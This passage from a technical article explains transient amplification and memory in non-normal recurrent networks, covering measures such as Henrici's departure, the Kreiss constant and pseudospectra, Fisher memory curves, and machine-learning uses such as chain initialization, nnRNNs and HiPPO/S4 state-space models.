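$$\frac{1}{\|r\|}\frac{d\|r\|}{dt} = \frac{r^\top (W_S - I)\, r}{\|r\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $r$ lies along the leading eigenvector of $W_S$. Some input therefore grows if and only if the largest eigenvalue of $W_S$ exceeds 1. The network is stable when all eigenvalues of $W$ have real parts below 1. In a symmetric network, $W$ and $W_S$ are the same matrix, so no input can grow if the network is stable. In the excitatory-inhibitory circuit above, growth requires $w$ to be larger than about 1.

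A randomly connected network can amplify while remaining stable only in a narrow range of connection strengths. If the weights have mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, a large network is stable for $g < 1$ and amplifies for $g > 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. It is non-normal for every $g > 0$, so below 0.71 it is non-normal but does not amplify. Even close to $g = 1$, only about 9% of directions grow initially, and the dynamics slow down because the network is near instability.

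Bondanelli and Ostojic also build amplifying networks on purpose. If $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal patterns of length 1, the connection matrix $W = \Delta\, u v^\top$ turns an input along $v$ into activity along $u$:

$$r(t) = e^{-t}\,(v + \Delta\, t\, u).$$

The component along $u$ peaks at $\Delta/e$ after one time constant. Amplification requires $\Delta > 2$ and does not slow the network. A network of $N$ units can hold up to about $N/\Delta^2$ such pairs before it becomes unstable, so stronger amplification allows fewer pairs. A thousand units can hold 62 pairs at $\Delta = 4$, where inputs grow about 1.5-fold, but only one at $\Delta \approx 27$, where they grow tenfold.

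The singular value decomposition of the matrix $e^{At}$, where $A = W - I$, identifies the inputs that a network amplifies. This matrix maps a starting state to the state at time $t$. Its largest singular value is the largest factor by which any input can grow by time $t$. The corresponding right singular vector is the input that grows most, and the left singular vector is the activity pattern it becomes. For $A$ with $k = 40$, the largest singular value peaks at 10.02, so the starting state $(0,1)$ is very nearly optimal.

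### What each measure captures

Researchers often summarize non-normality in a single number. The table applies four such measures to the two-unit matrix. In the last row, $k$ is still 40, but both units decay faster, at rates 30 and 31.

| Matrix | Henrici's departure | Eigenvector condition number | Numerical abscissa | Kreiss constant | Largest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | none |
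| $k=2$ | 2 | 4.2 | −0.4 | 1 | none |
| $k=40$ | 40 | 80 | 18.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| $k=40$, faster decay | 40 | 80 | −10.5 | 1 | none |

*Henrici's departure from normality* is the part of a matrix that its eigenvalues do not account for:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} |A_{ij}|^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}.$$

The departure from normality equals the combined size of the links between patterns in the Schur form, which here is $k$. Divided by the size of the whole matrix, $\sqrt{\sum_{ij}|A_{ij}|^2}$, it runs from 0 to 1 and is the square root of the feedforward share from the previous section. The departure itself ignores how quickly activity decays as it travels along the links, so the last two rows of the table have the same value. Like the feedforward share, it also ignores how the links connect to one another.

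The *condition number of the eigenvectors*, $\kappa$, measures how close they are to lining up. It is the largest singular value of $V$ divided by the smallest, where $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the eigenvectors are orthogonal and infinite if two of them coincide. It gives an upper bound on growth, $\|e^{At}\| \le \kappa\, e^{\alpha t}$, where $\alpha$ is the largest real part of any eigenvalue. (The norm of a matrix, here and below, is its largest singular value.) For $k = 40$, the bound at $t = \ln 2$ is 40, four times the true value. The bound can also be much looser. The matrix with $-1$ twice on its diagonal and a single link of 0.1 has only one eigenvector direction, so $\kappa$ is infinite, yet activity in it never grows.

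The *numerical abscissa* $\omega$ is the largest eigenvalue of $(A + A^\top)/2$, and it is the fastest rate at which any state can grow at time zero. For the two-unit matrix,

$$\omega = \frac{-3 + \sqrt{1 + k^2}}{2},$$

which is positive once $k$ exceeds $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ and is about 18.5 at $k = 40$. This is the same test as Bondanelli and Ostojic's, because $\omega$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_S$ minus 1. It gives an exact answer to whether growth is possible, but says little about how much there will be. The general bound $e^{\omega t}$ allows a factor of about 370,000 by the time the true growth peaks at 10. Running the same network a hundred times faster would raise $\omega$ to 1,850 and leave the peak at 10.

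The initial state that grows fastest at first is not the one that grows most. At $k = 40$, $(0.72, 0.70)$ grows fastest at first and peaks at 7.3. The state $(0,1)$ initially shrinks at rate 2 but later reaches 10.

The *Kreiss constant* addresses the peak. Its definition uses the *pseudospectrum*, the set of values that can become eigenvalues when the matrix changes by no more than a stated amount $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha_\varepsilon$ be the largest real part in that set. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives the constant and the theorem that makes it useful as

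$$\mathcal{K} = \sup_{\varepsilon > 0} \frac{\alpha_\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{K} \;\le\; \sup_{t \ge 0} \|e^{At}\| \;\le\; e\,n\,\mathcal{K},$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $e$ is 2.718. It may seem odd that sensitivity to changed weights should bound the growth of activity under unchanged ones. But a weak extra connection can only make a network unstable if the activity it passes on comes back much larger. In the example, adding a backward weight of 0.207 from the first unit to the second moves an eigenvalue from $-1$ to about $1.42$. The ratio of 1.42 to 0.207 is 6.9, so the unchanged network must amplify some input at least 6.9-fold.

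The upper limit is loose, about 38 for these two units, and it gets looser as $n$ grows. The constant also does not give the peak's timing or duration, as *Pseudospectra of Matrix Pencils for Transient Analysis of Differential-Algebraic Equations* (2016) notes for the lower bound. According to *Pseudospectrum and binary black hole merger transients* (2022), the numerical abscissa governs the onset of a transient, the Kreiss constant estimates its peak, and the ordinary eigenvalues control its late decay.

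In a discrete-time network, $x(t+1) = Jx(t)$, the largest singular value of $J$ replaces the numerical abscissa. It is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the norm of a state. The Kreiss constant becomes the supremum over $\varepsilon > 0$ of $(\rho_\varepsilon - 1)/\varepsilon$, where $\rho_\varepsilon$ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude that a change to $J$ of norm at most $\varepsilon$ can produce.

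The discrete chain with links of weight 1 is as non-normal as a matrix can be, with a Henrici departure of 1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its largest singular value is also 1, because each step moves activity along without enlarging it, and its Kreiss constant is 1, the same as for a stable normal matrix. The chain therefore does not amplify activity in this sense, although it holds an input for as many steps as it has stages.

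### One part in a million

The pseudospectrum reveals something about the chain that the Kreiss constant hides. Take 100 stages in discrete time, each passing its activity to the next with weight 1. All the eigenvalues are 0. Now add one connection of weight $\varepsilon$ from the last stage back to the first. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its entries satisfy

$$\lambda v_1 = \varepsilon v_{100}, \qquad \lambda v_j = v_{j-1} \quad (j = 2, \dots, 100).$$

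Following the links around the loop gives $\lambda^{100} = \varepsilon$, so the 100 eigenvalues lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius $\varepsilon^{1/100}$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the radius is $10^{-0.06} \approx 0.87$.

| Added weight | Size of every eigenvalue | Time constant it implies | Pulse after 99 steps | Pulse after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $10^{-16}$ | 0.69 | 2.7 steps | 1 | $10^{-16}$ |
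| $10^{-6}$ | 0.87 | 7.2 steps | 1 | $10^{-6}$ |
| $0.01$ | 0.955 | 22 steps | 1 | 0.01 |
| $1$ | 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

The network with the added weight of $10^{-6}$ behaves almost exactly as before. A pulse crosses the chain at full size, then comes back one millionth as large. The eigenvalues have moved most of the way from 0 to 1, but one could not infer from either position that the network remembers an input for 100 steps. The pseudospectrum, which covers every change of size up to $10^{-6}$ and not just this one connection, is a disc of radius about 0.88.

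In a normal matrix, by contrast, a change of size $\varepsilon$ moves no eigenvalue by more than $\varepsilon$.

This sensitivity can make the eigenvalues of a trained or fitted matrix misleading. A matrix fitted to recorded activity has errors in its entries much larger than a millionth. Rounding alone can shift the eigenvalues if the chain is hidden in patterns spread over all the units, as in the rotated network of the previous section. Double-precision arithmetic has errors of around $10^{-16}$, and the computed eigenvalues can come out near 0.7 when the true ones are 0. An eigenvalue of 0.955 in such a matrix might reflect real feedback or an error of 0.01 in one weight.

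A simple precaution is to change the matrix repeatedly by random amounts as large as its estimation error and recompute the eigenvalues each time. An eigenvalue that stays near 1 is some evidence of a persistent pattern. If the eigenvalues scatter widely, one should not convert them into time constants. It is safer to run the matrix forward from the actual input and examine the output.

Random changes to the *state* can mislead in a different way, by missing amplification that is confined to a few directions. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports trained recurrent networks whose largest singular value was 4 to 5.4 times their largest eigenvalue. Random perturbations of their activity decayed, and only perturbations aimed at the few amplified directions grew. On Sudoku, the same networks had a Henrici index of 0.08 to 0.10. These results are compatible. Suppose a network has 2,500 patterns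 with the same eigenvalue $\rho$, and a single link of strength $5\rho$ between two of them. Its largest singular value is about $5.2\rho$, but its Henrici departure on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.10, and a random state grows or shrinks by almost exactly the factor $\rho$ in one step.

Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, found a much higher departure in a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network trained to classify images. At its fixed points, the largest eigenvalue had a median size of 0.15 and the largest singular value had a median of 3.2. The departure was 0.99, compared with 0.93 for the same architecture with an untrained recurrent part and 0.71 for a purely random matrix. Training had clearly made the network more non-normal, but Hannagan leaves the function of the non-normality open. He tested whether the hidden chain in the Jacobian explained the waves of activity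 that travel across the network's neurons, and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between a neuron's place in the chain and the time of its peak.

### Equal non-normality, unequal amplification

In *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks*, Poggialini, Di Santo and colleagues (2025) studied whether the degree of non-normality determines the amount of amplification. They modelled three linked populations, each containing excitatory and inhibitory neurons, arranged in either a ring or a feedforward line. They measured amplification by *reactivity*, another name for the numerical abscissa.

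In the ring, the alignment of the key eigenvectors depends on the difference between excitation and inhibition divided by their sum, while reactivity depends on the difference and the sum separately. Strengthening all the couplings while holding this ratio fixed can therefore produce more amplification from the same non-normality. The eigenvectors of the balanced circuit from earlier in this section likewise depend only on $q$, but its amplification also depends on $w$. With $q = 1.1$ and $w = 4$, a pulse to the difference pattern raises the sum pattern to 2.6. With $w = 0.5$, the sum pattern reaches only 0.38 and the total size never grows.

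The arrangement of the populations mattered too. Connecting them in a ring had the same effect as strengthening excitation within a single population. Connecting them in a line raised reactivity even when the balance within each population was held constant. The result for the line is weaker than it sounds, because Poggialini and colleagues had no single number for the line's total non-normality and so could not match it to the ring's. The networks were also tiny. But one counterexample is enough to establish the main point, and their ring is one.

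A related practical problem is how to make a network amplify when its wiring is already given, for instance by a map of a real brain circuit. Ferguson (2026), in *DAGGER*, proposes a method that keeps every connection, its sign and each unit's own decay, and changes only the strengths. The name stands for Directed Acyclic Graph Guided Edge Reweighting. It works roughly as follows:

1. Put the units in an order that leaves as little total weight as possible on backward connections.
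2. Score each connection by how many places forward it reaches, with a small penalty if it lies in a short loop.
3. Assign the largest existing weight to the connection with the highest score, the next largest to the next, and so on.
4. Multiply all the connections by one common factor, so that the slowest eigenvalue has a real part of $-0.03$.

A parameter $\beta$ can stretch the weights before step 3, multiplying the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest by $e^\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, the network has its original weights, rearranged and scaled by the common factor.

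In random networks of 200 units, the average peak amplification was about 7 at $\beta = 0$ and 73 at $\beta = 5$. Ferguson compared this with two search methods. The first adjusts the weights to increase the numerical abscissa directly. Its networks peaked at only about 4, which illustrates how poorly initial growth predicts the peak. The second, adapted from an earlier method for producing *stability-optimized circuits*, reached about 26, though with large variation between networks. The abstract's claim that DAGGER matches or exceeds gradient-based methods when it preserves the original weights is therefore true of the first method but not the second. DAGGER reaches higher peaks than both once $\beta$ is large enough. It also needs only about 45 eigenvalue computations per network, compared with 1,500 for the second method.

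In one 200-unit network, Ferguson found that backward connections carried 38% of the weight at the start. DAGGER cut this to 18% at $\beta = 0$, and the resulting network peaked at 3.7. The stability-optimized version peaked at 10 with 37% of its weight still on backward connections. So a network can amplify strongly without its wiring diagram looking like a feedforward chain, at least in the ordering of units that Ferguson used.

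### Why amplification is not integration

Suppose the second unit of the $k = 40$ pair receives a constant input of 1. The activity of the first unit is then

$$x_1(t) = 20\,(1 - e^{-t})^2.$$

It is 8 at $t = 1$, 15 at $t = 2$ and 19.7 at $t = 5$, and it never exceeds 20. Over a short trial this could look like accumulation, but the network adds almost nothing after about five time units, whereas an integrator's output would keep climbing at a steady rate.

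Amplification by itself doesn't lengthen memory, and in a linear network without noise one can see exactly why. Whatever the value of $k$, any output of the pair after a pulse to the second unit is a combination of $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-2t}$. Reading out $x_2 + (2/k)\,x_1$ gives

$$y(t) = 2e^{-t} - e^{-2t},$$

which starts out level and has fallen to 0.60 by $t = 1$, compared with 0.37 for a single unit that decays at rate 1. The readout has gained some memory from having two stages. It has gained none from amplification, because $k$ cancels out. A larger $k$ helps only if noise enters after the amplification, where a larger signal is easier to detect.

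To integrate, a network also needs either the finely tuned feedback of a line attractor or a long chain with a suitable readout. Bondanelli and Ostojic name feedback and longer hidden chains as the two ways to prolong the strong but short transients in their networks. Longer chains reduce the number of inputs the network can handle.

A strongly amplifying network can become a line attractor with very little feedback. If the first unit of the $k = 40$ pair sends a connection of 0.05 back to the second, the eigenvalues become 0 and $-3$. The network then has a line of fixed points along $(40, 1)$, and after a unit pulse to the second unit, activity settles at $(13.3, 0.33)$. This line attractor is still strongly non-normal by every measure in the table.

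## How much can non-normal networks remember, and how has machine learning used them?

Amplification helps a network remember only if some of the noise enters after the signal has grown. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) based a measure of memory on this idea and found an upper limit on it.

### The Fisher memory curve

Take a linear network in which every unit receives fresh noise at every step:

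$$x(t+1) = W x(t) + v\,s(t) + z(t).$$

Here $s$ is the input, $v$ is a vector of length 1 that distributes it over the units, and $z$ is independent noise with variance 1 in each unit. *Fisher information* measures how strongly a small change in some quantity alters the distribution of what one observes. The *Fisher memory curve* $J(k)$ is the information that the present state holds about the input that arrived $k$ steps ago:

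$$J(k) = v^\top (W^k)^\top C^{-1} W^k v, \qquad C = \sum_{j \ge 0} W^j (W^j)^\top.$$

The vector $W^k v$ is what remains of a unit input after $k$ steps, and $C$ is the covariance of the accumulated noise. If all the other inputs were known, the best unbiased estimate of this input would have variance $1/J(k)$. $J(k)$ cannot exceed 1, because noise of variance 1 arrives with each input.

For a single unit with feedback $w$ below 1, the accumulated noise has variance $1/(1-w^2)$, so

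$$J(k) = w^{2k}(1-w^2).$$

These values add up to 1 for every $w$, so slower decay spreads the same total over more inputs. At $w = 0.9$, the most recent input has $J = 0.19$ and an input from 99 steps ago has $J$ close to zero. At $w = 0.99$, the two values are 0.020 and 0.0027. At $w = 1$, the noise variance grows without limit, but if the unit starts from a known state, each of the first $n$ inputs has $J = 1/n$ after $n$ steps, and the total is again 1.

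In a normal network, each eigenvector pattern behaves like one such unit with its own independent noise. Let $v_a$ be the component of the input along pattern $a$. Then $J(k) = \sum_a |v_a|^2\,|\lambda_a|^{2k}(1-|\lambda_a|^2)$, and summing over all $k$ leaves $\sum_a |v_a|^2 = 1$. Ganguli and his coauthors thus showed that a normal network has a total memory of exactly 1, however many units it has. They also showed that a network of $N$ units has a total memory of at most $N$, and that getting close to this limit requires a hidden feedforward structure with the input entering at its start.

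### Why a chain can exceed the limit

In a chain, let $a_m$ be the size of a unit pulse after it has crossed $m$ links, with $a_0 = 1$. The noise that enters at a later stage misses all the amplification before that stage. Measured relative to the signal, its variance is therefore only $1/a_m^2$, and adding up the contributions gives

$$J(k) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/a_1^2 + 1/a_2^2 + \dots + 1/a_k^2}.$$

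The table applies this formula to chains of 100 stages.

| Links | Size of a pulse at the last stage | $J(99)$ | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.000004 | 3.0 |
| All 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 5.2 |
| All 1.05 | 125 | 0.093 | 12.1 |
| Pulse grows as 1, 2, 3, …, 100 | 100 | 0.61 | 63 |
| All 3.16 | $3 \times 10^{49}$ | 0.90 | 90 |

No normal network can have a $J(99)$ above 0.0037.

The third and fourth chains amplify a pulse by similar amounts overall, but the fourth remembers five times as much. Its first link doubles the pulse, so noise added after that matters little. With links of 1.05, the pulse takes about 14 links to double, so noise added in the early stages matters much more. In the fourth chain, the squared size of the pulse grows faster than linearly with time, so the sum in the denominator stays finite however long the chain is. Ganguli's *Fisher information, compressed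 sensing, and the origins of sequence memory* gives the general pattern for uniform links. As the chain gets longer, total memory levels off if the gain is below 1, grows like $\log N$ if the gain is exactly 1, and grows in proportion to $N$ if the gain is above 1.

These totals depend on where the input enters the network. In the chain with links of 1, an input to stage $j$ has a total memory of $1/j + 1/(j+1) + \dots + 1/100$. This is 5.2 for the first stage and 0.01 for the last, and the average over all stages is exactly 1. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Lee, 2026) shows that the average over input directions is 1 for any matrix and any horizon. Non-normality therefore increases memory for some inputs and decreases it for others.

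### Remembering the inputs or remembering their sum

The Fisher memory curve treats each input separately, but an integrator only has to keep their total, and for that task the ranking can reverse. The table gives the variance of the output error when a network has to report the sum of its last 100 inputs, with the same noise as before. For the growing chain, the output divides each stage's activity by the amplification it has received.

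| Network | Noise-free start | After 1,000 earlier steps of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit, $w = 1$ | 100 | 1,100 |
| Chain, links of 1 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| Chain, pulse grows as 1, 2, 3, …, 100 | 160 | 160 |

No network can get the variance below 100, because each of the 100 inputs arrives with inseparable noise of variance 1. The single unit reaches this limit exactly if it starts with no accumulated noise. In that case, a perfectly tuned line attractor is the best possible integrator, although its Fisher memory for each individual input is poor. The chains have the advantage of discarding old noise when it reaches the end. A circuit that runs continuously needs to discard old noise, unless something resets the circuit or a later stage subtracts its value at the start of the trial.

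In *Noise Tolerance of Attractor and Feedforward Memory Models* (2012), Lim and Goldman compared how well the two kinds of network preserve the size of one brief stimulus. Among purely linear networks, the feedforward ones did better because they could amplify the signal faster than noise accumulated, while attractor networks had to leak to keep noise from building up. Attractor networks could do better if the arrival of a stimulus reset the noise, or if neurons had a limited range of activity.

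A rough calculation with 100 neurons shows why the limited range matters so much. The calculation caps each neuron's signal at 1 and lets the stimulus drive as many neurons as the design can use. A chain that must last 100 steps has only one neuron per stage and can't amplify the signal, so its $J(99)$ is 0.01. An attractor can hold the stimulus in all 100 neurons at once, which multiplies its squared signal by 100. Its $J(99)$ is 0.37 with the best leak and no reset, or 1 with a reset and no leak.

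Ganguli and his coauthors found that saturation lowers the maximum total memory from $N$ to about $\sqrt{N}$. To approach this limit, a network has to spread the signal over more neurons instead of driving each one harder. Ganguli's slides describe a chain that does this, in which layer $k$ has about $k$ neurons and its outgoing connections have strengths of about $1/k$. Each neuron then receives the average of the previous layer's activity, which keeps the signal level while partly canceling the noise. If each neuron receives independent noise of variance 1, a pulse that has reached layer 135 still has $J = 0.18$, compared with 0.007 at the same depth in a chain with one neuron per layer and connection strengths of 1. But 135 layers take about 9,000 neurons, and with a time constant of 10 milliseconds they hold the pulse for 1.35 seconds.

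### Starting a network as a chain

Machine learning researchers came to non-normal networks through a different problem, vanishing and exploding gradients. Training adjusts a network's weights by sending an error signal backwards through its past steps, multiplying the signal by the transposed Jacobian at each step. If the matrix shrinks the signal, the network learns nothing from early inputs, and if it enlarges the signal, training becomes unstable. A popular remedy was to start with an orthogonal recurrent matrix, or to force the matrix to stay orthogonal, because orthogonal matrices preserve length. They are also normal, so their total Fisher memory is 1.

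Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, proposed starting training from a chain of units. For their memory tasks, they set every link from one unit to the next to a value between 0.99 and 1.05, set all other recurrent weights to zero, and fed the input into the first few units. A second version added weak backward links. Training could then change any weight. The comparison networks started from either a scaled identity matrix, which makes each unit sum its input over time perfectly or nearly perfectly, or a scaled random orthogonal matrix.

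One reason to expect a chain to have an advantage even without noise is that a nonlinearity $f$ mixes inputs less in a chain than in an identity network. After $N$ steps, the units of a chain hold $f(s_N)$, $f(f(s_{N-1}))$ and so on, each a distorted copy of a single input. In the identity network, every unit holds $f(\dots f(f(s_1)+s_2)\dots + s_N)$, which mixes all the inputs. Orhan and Pitkow confirmed the advantage in simulations, where a linear decoder recovered the input from 99 steps earlier more accurately from a nonlinear chain than from a nonlinear orthogonal network.

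Their hardest test was the copy task, in which a network reads ten symbols and must reproduce them 490 steps after reading them. With 100 units, 46 of the 462 runs that started from a chain got below half the error of a random baseline, as did 11 of the 462 that started from a chain with backward links. None of the runs that started from a normal matrix did, even with 594 runs for each type of normal matrix.

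A pure chain of 100 units could not have held the symbols, because its state depends only on the last 100 inputs, with or without a nonlinearity. Every successful network must therefore have acquired feedback during training. The chain was a better starting point, at least in this setup and with a success rate of 10%. Normal networks can also learn the task. Orhan and Pitkow acknowledge that an earlier network with 128 units, which kept its recurrent matrix unitary (the complex version of orthogonal) throughout training, learned it easily.

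The gains were much smaller on text prediction. The next table gives the error in bits per character (lower is better) on two standard datasets, the Penn Treebank and enwik8. The last row shows a *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which uses learned gates to control what it stores and discards.

| Starting matrix | Penn Treebank | enwik8 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled identity | 1.312 | 1.783 |
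| Random orthogonal | 1.312 | 1.843 |
| Chain | 1.308 | 1.803 |
| Chain with backward links | 1.307 | 1.774 |
| Three-layer LSTM | 1.175 | 1.232 |

On the first collection, the gap between the best chain and the LSTM is about 25 times the gap between the best chain and the orthogonal start. Starting the LSTM's recurrent matrices as chains gave no improvement over starting them as orthogonal matrices.

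Orhan and Pitkow also looked for chains in networks that had not started as chains. They sent in one pulse, let the network run for 100 steps, sorted the units by when their activity peaked, and averaged the weights between units at each distance in that order. In networks trained from identity or orthogonal matrices, connections from earlier-peaking to later-peaking units were on average stronger than those in the opposite direction. Henrici's departure rose from zero to 2.7 in networks trained from random orthogonal matrices, both on an addition task and on recognizing digits from shuffled pixels. These networks had 100 and 25 units respectively, so if training barely changed the overall magnitude of the weights, that is roughly 0.27 and 0.54 on the scale from 0 to 1. Training added non-normality, but Orhan and Pitkow did not remove the forward links to see whether performance fell, so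 the measurements do not establish that the networks needed it.

### Training the chain and the feedback separately

Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, built the Schur form into the network, so that training could control the eigenvalues without forcing the eigenvectors to be orthogonal. The recurrent matrix is

$$V = P(\Lambda + T)P^\top.$$

1. A special update rule keeps the patterns in the columns of $P$ orthogonal during training.
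2. $\Lambda$ contains two-by-two blocks, each of which rotates activity between two patterns and multiplies its size by a factor $\gamma$. A penalty holds each $\gamma$ close to 1.
3. $T$ contains only the one-way links between patterns, which training adjusts freely apart from a mild penalty on their size.

The network is orthogonal when $T = 0$ and every $\gamma = 1$. Training determines how much non-normality to add, so the amount in the trained network is informative.

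On a copy task with a delay of 200 steps, the nnRNN learned as fast and as well as orthogonal networks, and $T$ stayed practically zero. On shuffled-pixel digits, it also matched orthogonal networks but developed weak links. On the Penn Treebank, it developed a structured $T$ with a visible chain. With 1,024 units and training sequences of 150 characters, an ordinary network initialized with an orthogonal matrix scored 1.62 bits per character, the best network constrained to be orthogonal scored 1.51, the nnRNN scored 1.47 and an LSTM scored 1.37. Part of the nnRNN's gain over the orthogonal network came from having more adjustable weights. With equal numbers of weights, the orthogonal network scored 1.49 and the nnRNN scored 1.47.

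The two papers seem to disagree about copying. Orhan and Pitkow found that chains helped, while Kerg and colleagues found that training avoided them. Differences in setup explain much of the disagreement. Kerg and colleagues used an activation function that initially leaves activity unchanged, and they describe this choice as critical for the task. Orhan and Pitkow's orthogonal networks had a nonlinearity that distorted activity at every step, and nothing kept their matrices orthogonal once training began. A network that only has to hold symbols under nearly linear, noise-free conditions gains little from a chain.

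Non-normality also has a cost in training. Even if every eigenvalue is 1, one-way links enlarge the backward error signal. Kerg and colleagues prove for a family of triangular matrices that this growth is polynomial in the number of steps, which is eventually much slower than the exponential growth caused by an eigenvalue above 1. For two patterns with a link of 0.1, the matrix and its 100th power are

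$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvalue of 1.1 would give a factor of about 13,800 in the same time.

In a large network, the polynomial limit can take a long time to apply. If 1,024 such patterns are connected in a row, each with feedback 1 and a link of 0.1 to the next, a unit pulse to the first grows after 100 steps to a total of $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$ across all the patterns, exactly as if the eigenvalue were 1.1. The limit takes hold only once activity has reached the end of the row. When Kerg and colleagues fixed every $\gamma$ at 1, one of five text-prediction runs failed at a sequence length of 150, and two of five failed at 300. When they used the penalty instead, $\gamma$ settled at about 0.958 on average. That value alone implies a time constant of 23 steps, so longer memories in those networks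 had to depend on the links or on a few patterns with a larger $\gamma$.

### From delay lines to state-space models

Another line of work uses a *reservoir*, a network whose recurrent weights are fixed, often at random values, while only the output is trained. Ganguli's slides describe a well-known reservoir of 135 neurons that held information for about one second, which was no great gain because its synapses already had time constants of one second. Ganguli attributed this to the network being "too normal". A *delay-line reservoir* instead connects its neurons in a chain, which keeps the last $N$ inputs in order.

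Without noise, however, a chain has little advantage over a normal network. Joining the ends of a 100-unit chain makes a ring. If every link has a weight of 0.98, the ring's matrix is normal, so its total Fisher memory under noise is 1. When random inputs enter one unit and there is no noise, each unit mainly holds one of the last 100 inputs, with weak echoes of inputs from earlier laps. The squared correlation between a unit's activity and that input is $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$. If the inputs are mostly zero, a noise-free network can even hold a sequence longer than its number of units, which Ganguli and Sompolinsky set out to show in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*. According to the slides, this works with scaled orthogonal connectivity, which is also normal.

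Digital networks have little internal noise, so their designers have worried more about how many units a memory takes. The *Legendre memory unit*, which Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith introduced in 2019, approximates the input over a sliding window by a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard set of curves of increasing complexity. Each unit holds the coefficient of one polynomial. With two units and a window of 1 second, the equations are

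$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} m + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} u(t).$$

The first coefficient, $m_1$, approximates the average of the input over the window. Multiplied by the window's length, it is a sum of recent inputs, like the output of a chain. The response of $m_1$ to a unit pulse should therefore be 1 for one second and then 0, but it is actually $e^{-2t}(\cos\sqrt{2}t + 2\sqrt{2}\sin\sqrt{2}t)$.

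| Output after a unit pulse | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legendre memory, 2 units | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Chain, 2 stages of 0.5 s | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Chain, 10 stages of 0.1 s | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Two Legendre units do nearly as well as ten stages of a chain. Their matrix is non-normal, but the units don't form a pure chain because each drives the other. The matrix's eigenvalues are $-2 \pm 1.41i$, so activity rotates as it decays.

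*HiPPO*, which Gu, Dao and colleagues presented in 2020, extends the idea to a window that stretches to cover the whole past. Its matrix became the starting point for the *state-space models* that followed, networks that stack linear recurrent layers with nonlinear steps between them. For two and for more units, the equation is

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{1}{t}\,(Ac + Bu), \qquad A = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \sqrt3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ \sqrt3 \end{pmatrix},$$

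and in general, numbering from zero, $A$ has $-(n+1)$ on the diagonal, $-\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)}$ below it and zero above. Stretching the window changes each coefficient by an amount that depends on the polynomials of the same and lower degrees, and never on higher ones. The links therefore run one way, and a triangular matrix with any links at all is non-normal. The first coefficient is the average of all past input, and $t$ times that coefficient is the exact integral. This integrator has no line of fixed points. It has a leak that weakens as $1/t$, and an external clock multiplies the result by the elapsed time.

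Early state-space models dropped the factor $1/t$ and kept the matrix. To run the recurrence quickly over long sequences, one would like to *diagonalize* it, which means describing activity as a combination of eigenvectors so that each component needs only its own multiplication at each step. For HiPPO this fails numerically. In the eigenvector with eigenvalue $-(j+1)$, entry $i$ has size

$$\sqrt{2i+1}\,\binom{i+j}{i-j}.$$

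With 64 units and $j = 28$, the first nonzero entry is about 7.5 and the last is more than $10^{25}$ times larger. Describing ordinary activity in these terms requires very large components that almost cancel, but double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

Gu, Goel and Ré found a way around this in 2021 with their model S4. Adding $\frac{1}{2}BB^\top$ to $A$ gives, in the two-unit case,

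$$A + \tfrac12 BB^\top = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.87 \\ -0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is normal. The same cancellation works for any number of units. S4 diagonalizes the normal part, whose eigenvectors are orthogonal and therefore numerically safe, and accounts for the subtracted term separately. A simpler successor, S4D, discards that term altogether and keeps only independent patterns. Gu and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with the input weights halved, its responses approach those of the full HiPPO matrix as the number of units grows. Another approach, by Yu and colleagues in 2023, changes the matrix by a small amount before diagonalizing it. The same sensitivity that makes the pseudospectrum large then becomes useful, because a slight change can give much better-behaved eigenvectors.

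Many later state-space models, including Mamba, also use diagonal recurrent matrices, so the memory patterns within each layer no longer drive one another. This need not reduce memory when there is no noise, since a normal network arranged as a ring can then store as much as a chain. The lost interaction also matters less when nonlinear steps and further layers follow.

### Recent results

The strongest recent argument for non-normal memory comes from neuroscience, where noise is unavoidable. Ritter and Chadwick trained linear networks to tell two brief stimuli apart after a delay, with noise throughout and, in some versions, a penalty on activity. In the best networks, activity passed through a one-way sequence of rotating pairs of patterns, unlike in an attractor or a plain chain. This structure resembled a Legendre memory unit but was more accurate on this task. Plain feedforward networks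 also tolerated noise well, but their energy use, measured as squared activity summed over time, grew exponentially with the number of neurons, while that of the optimized networks fell as neurons were added.

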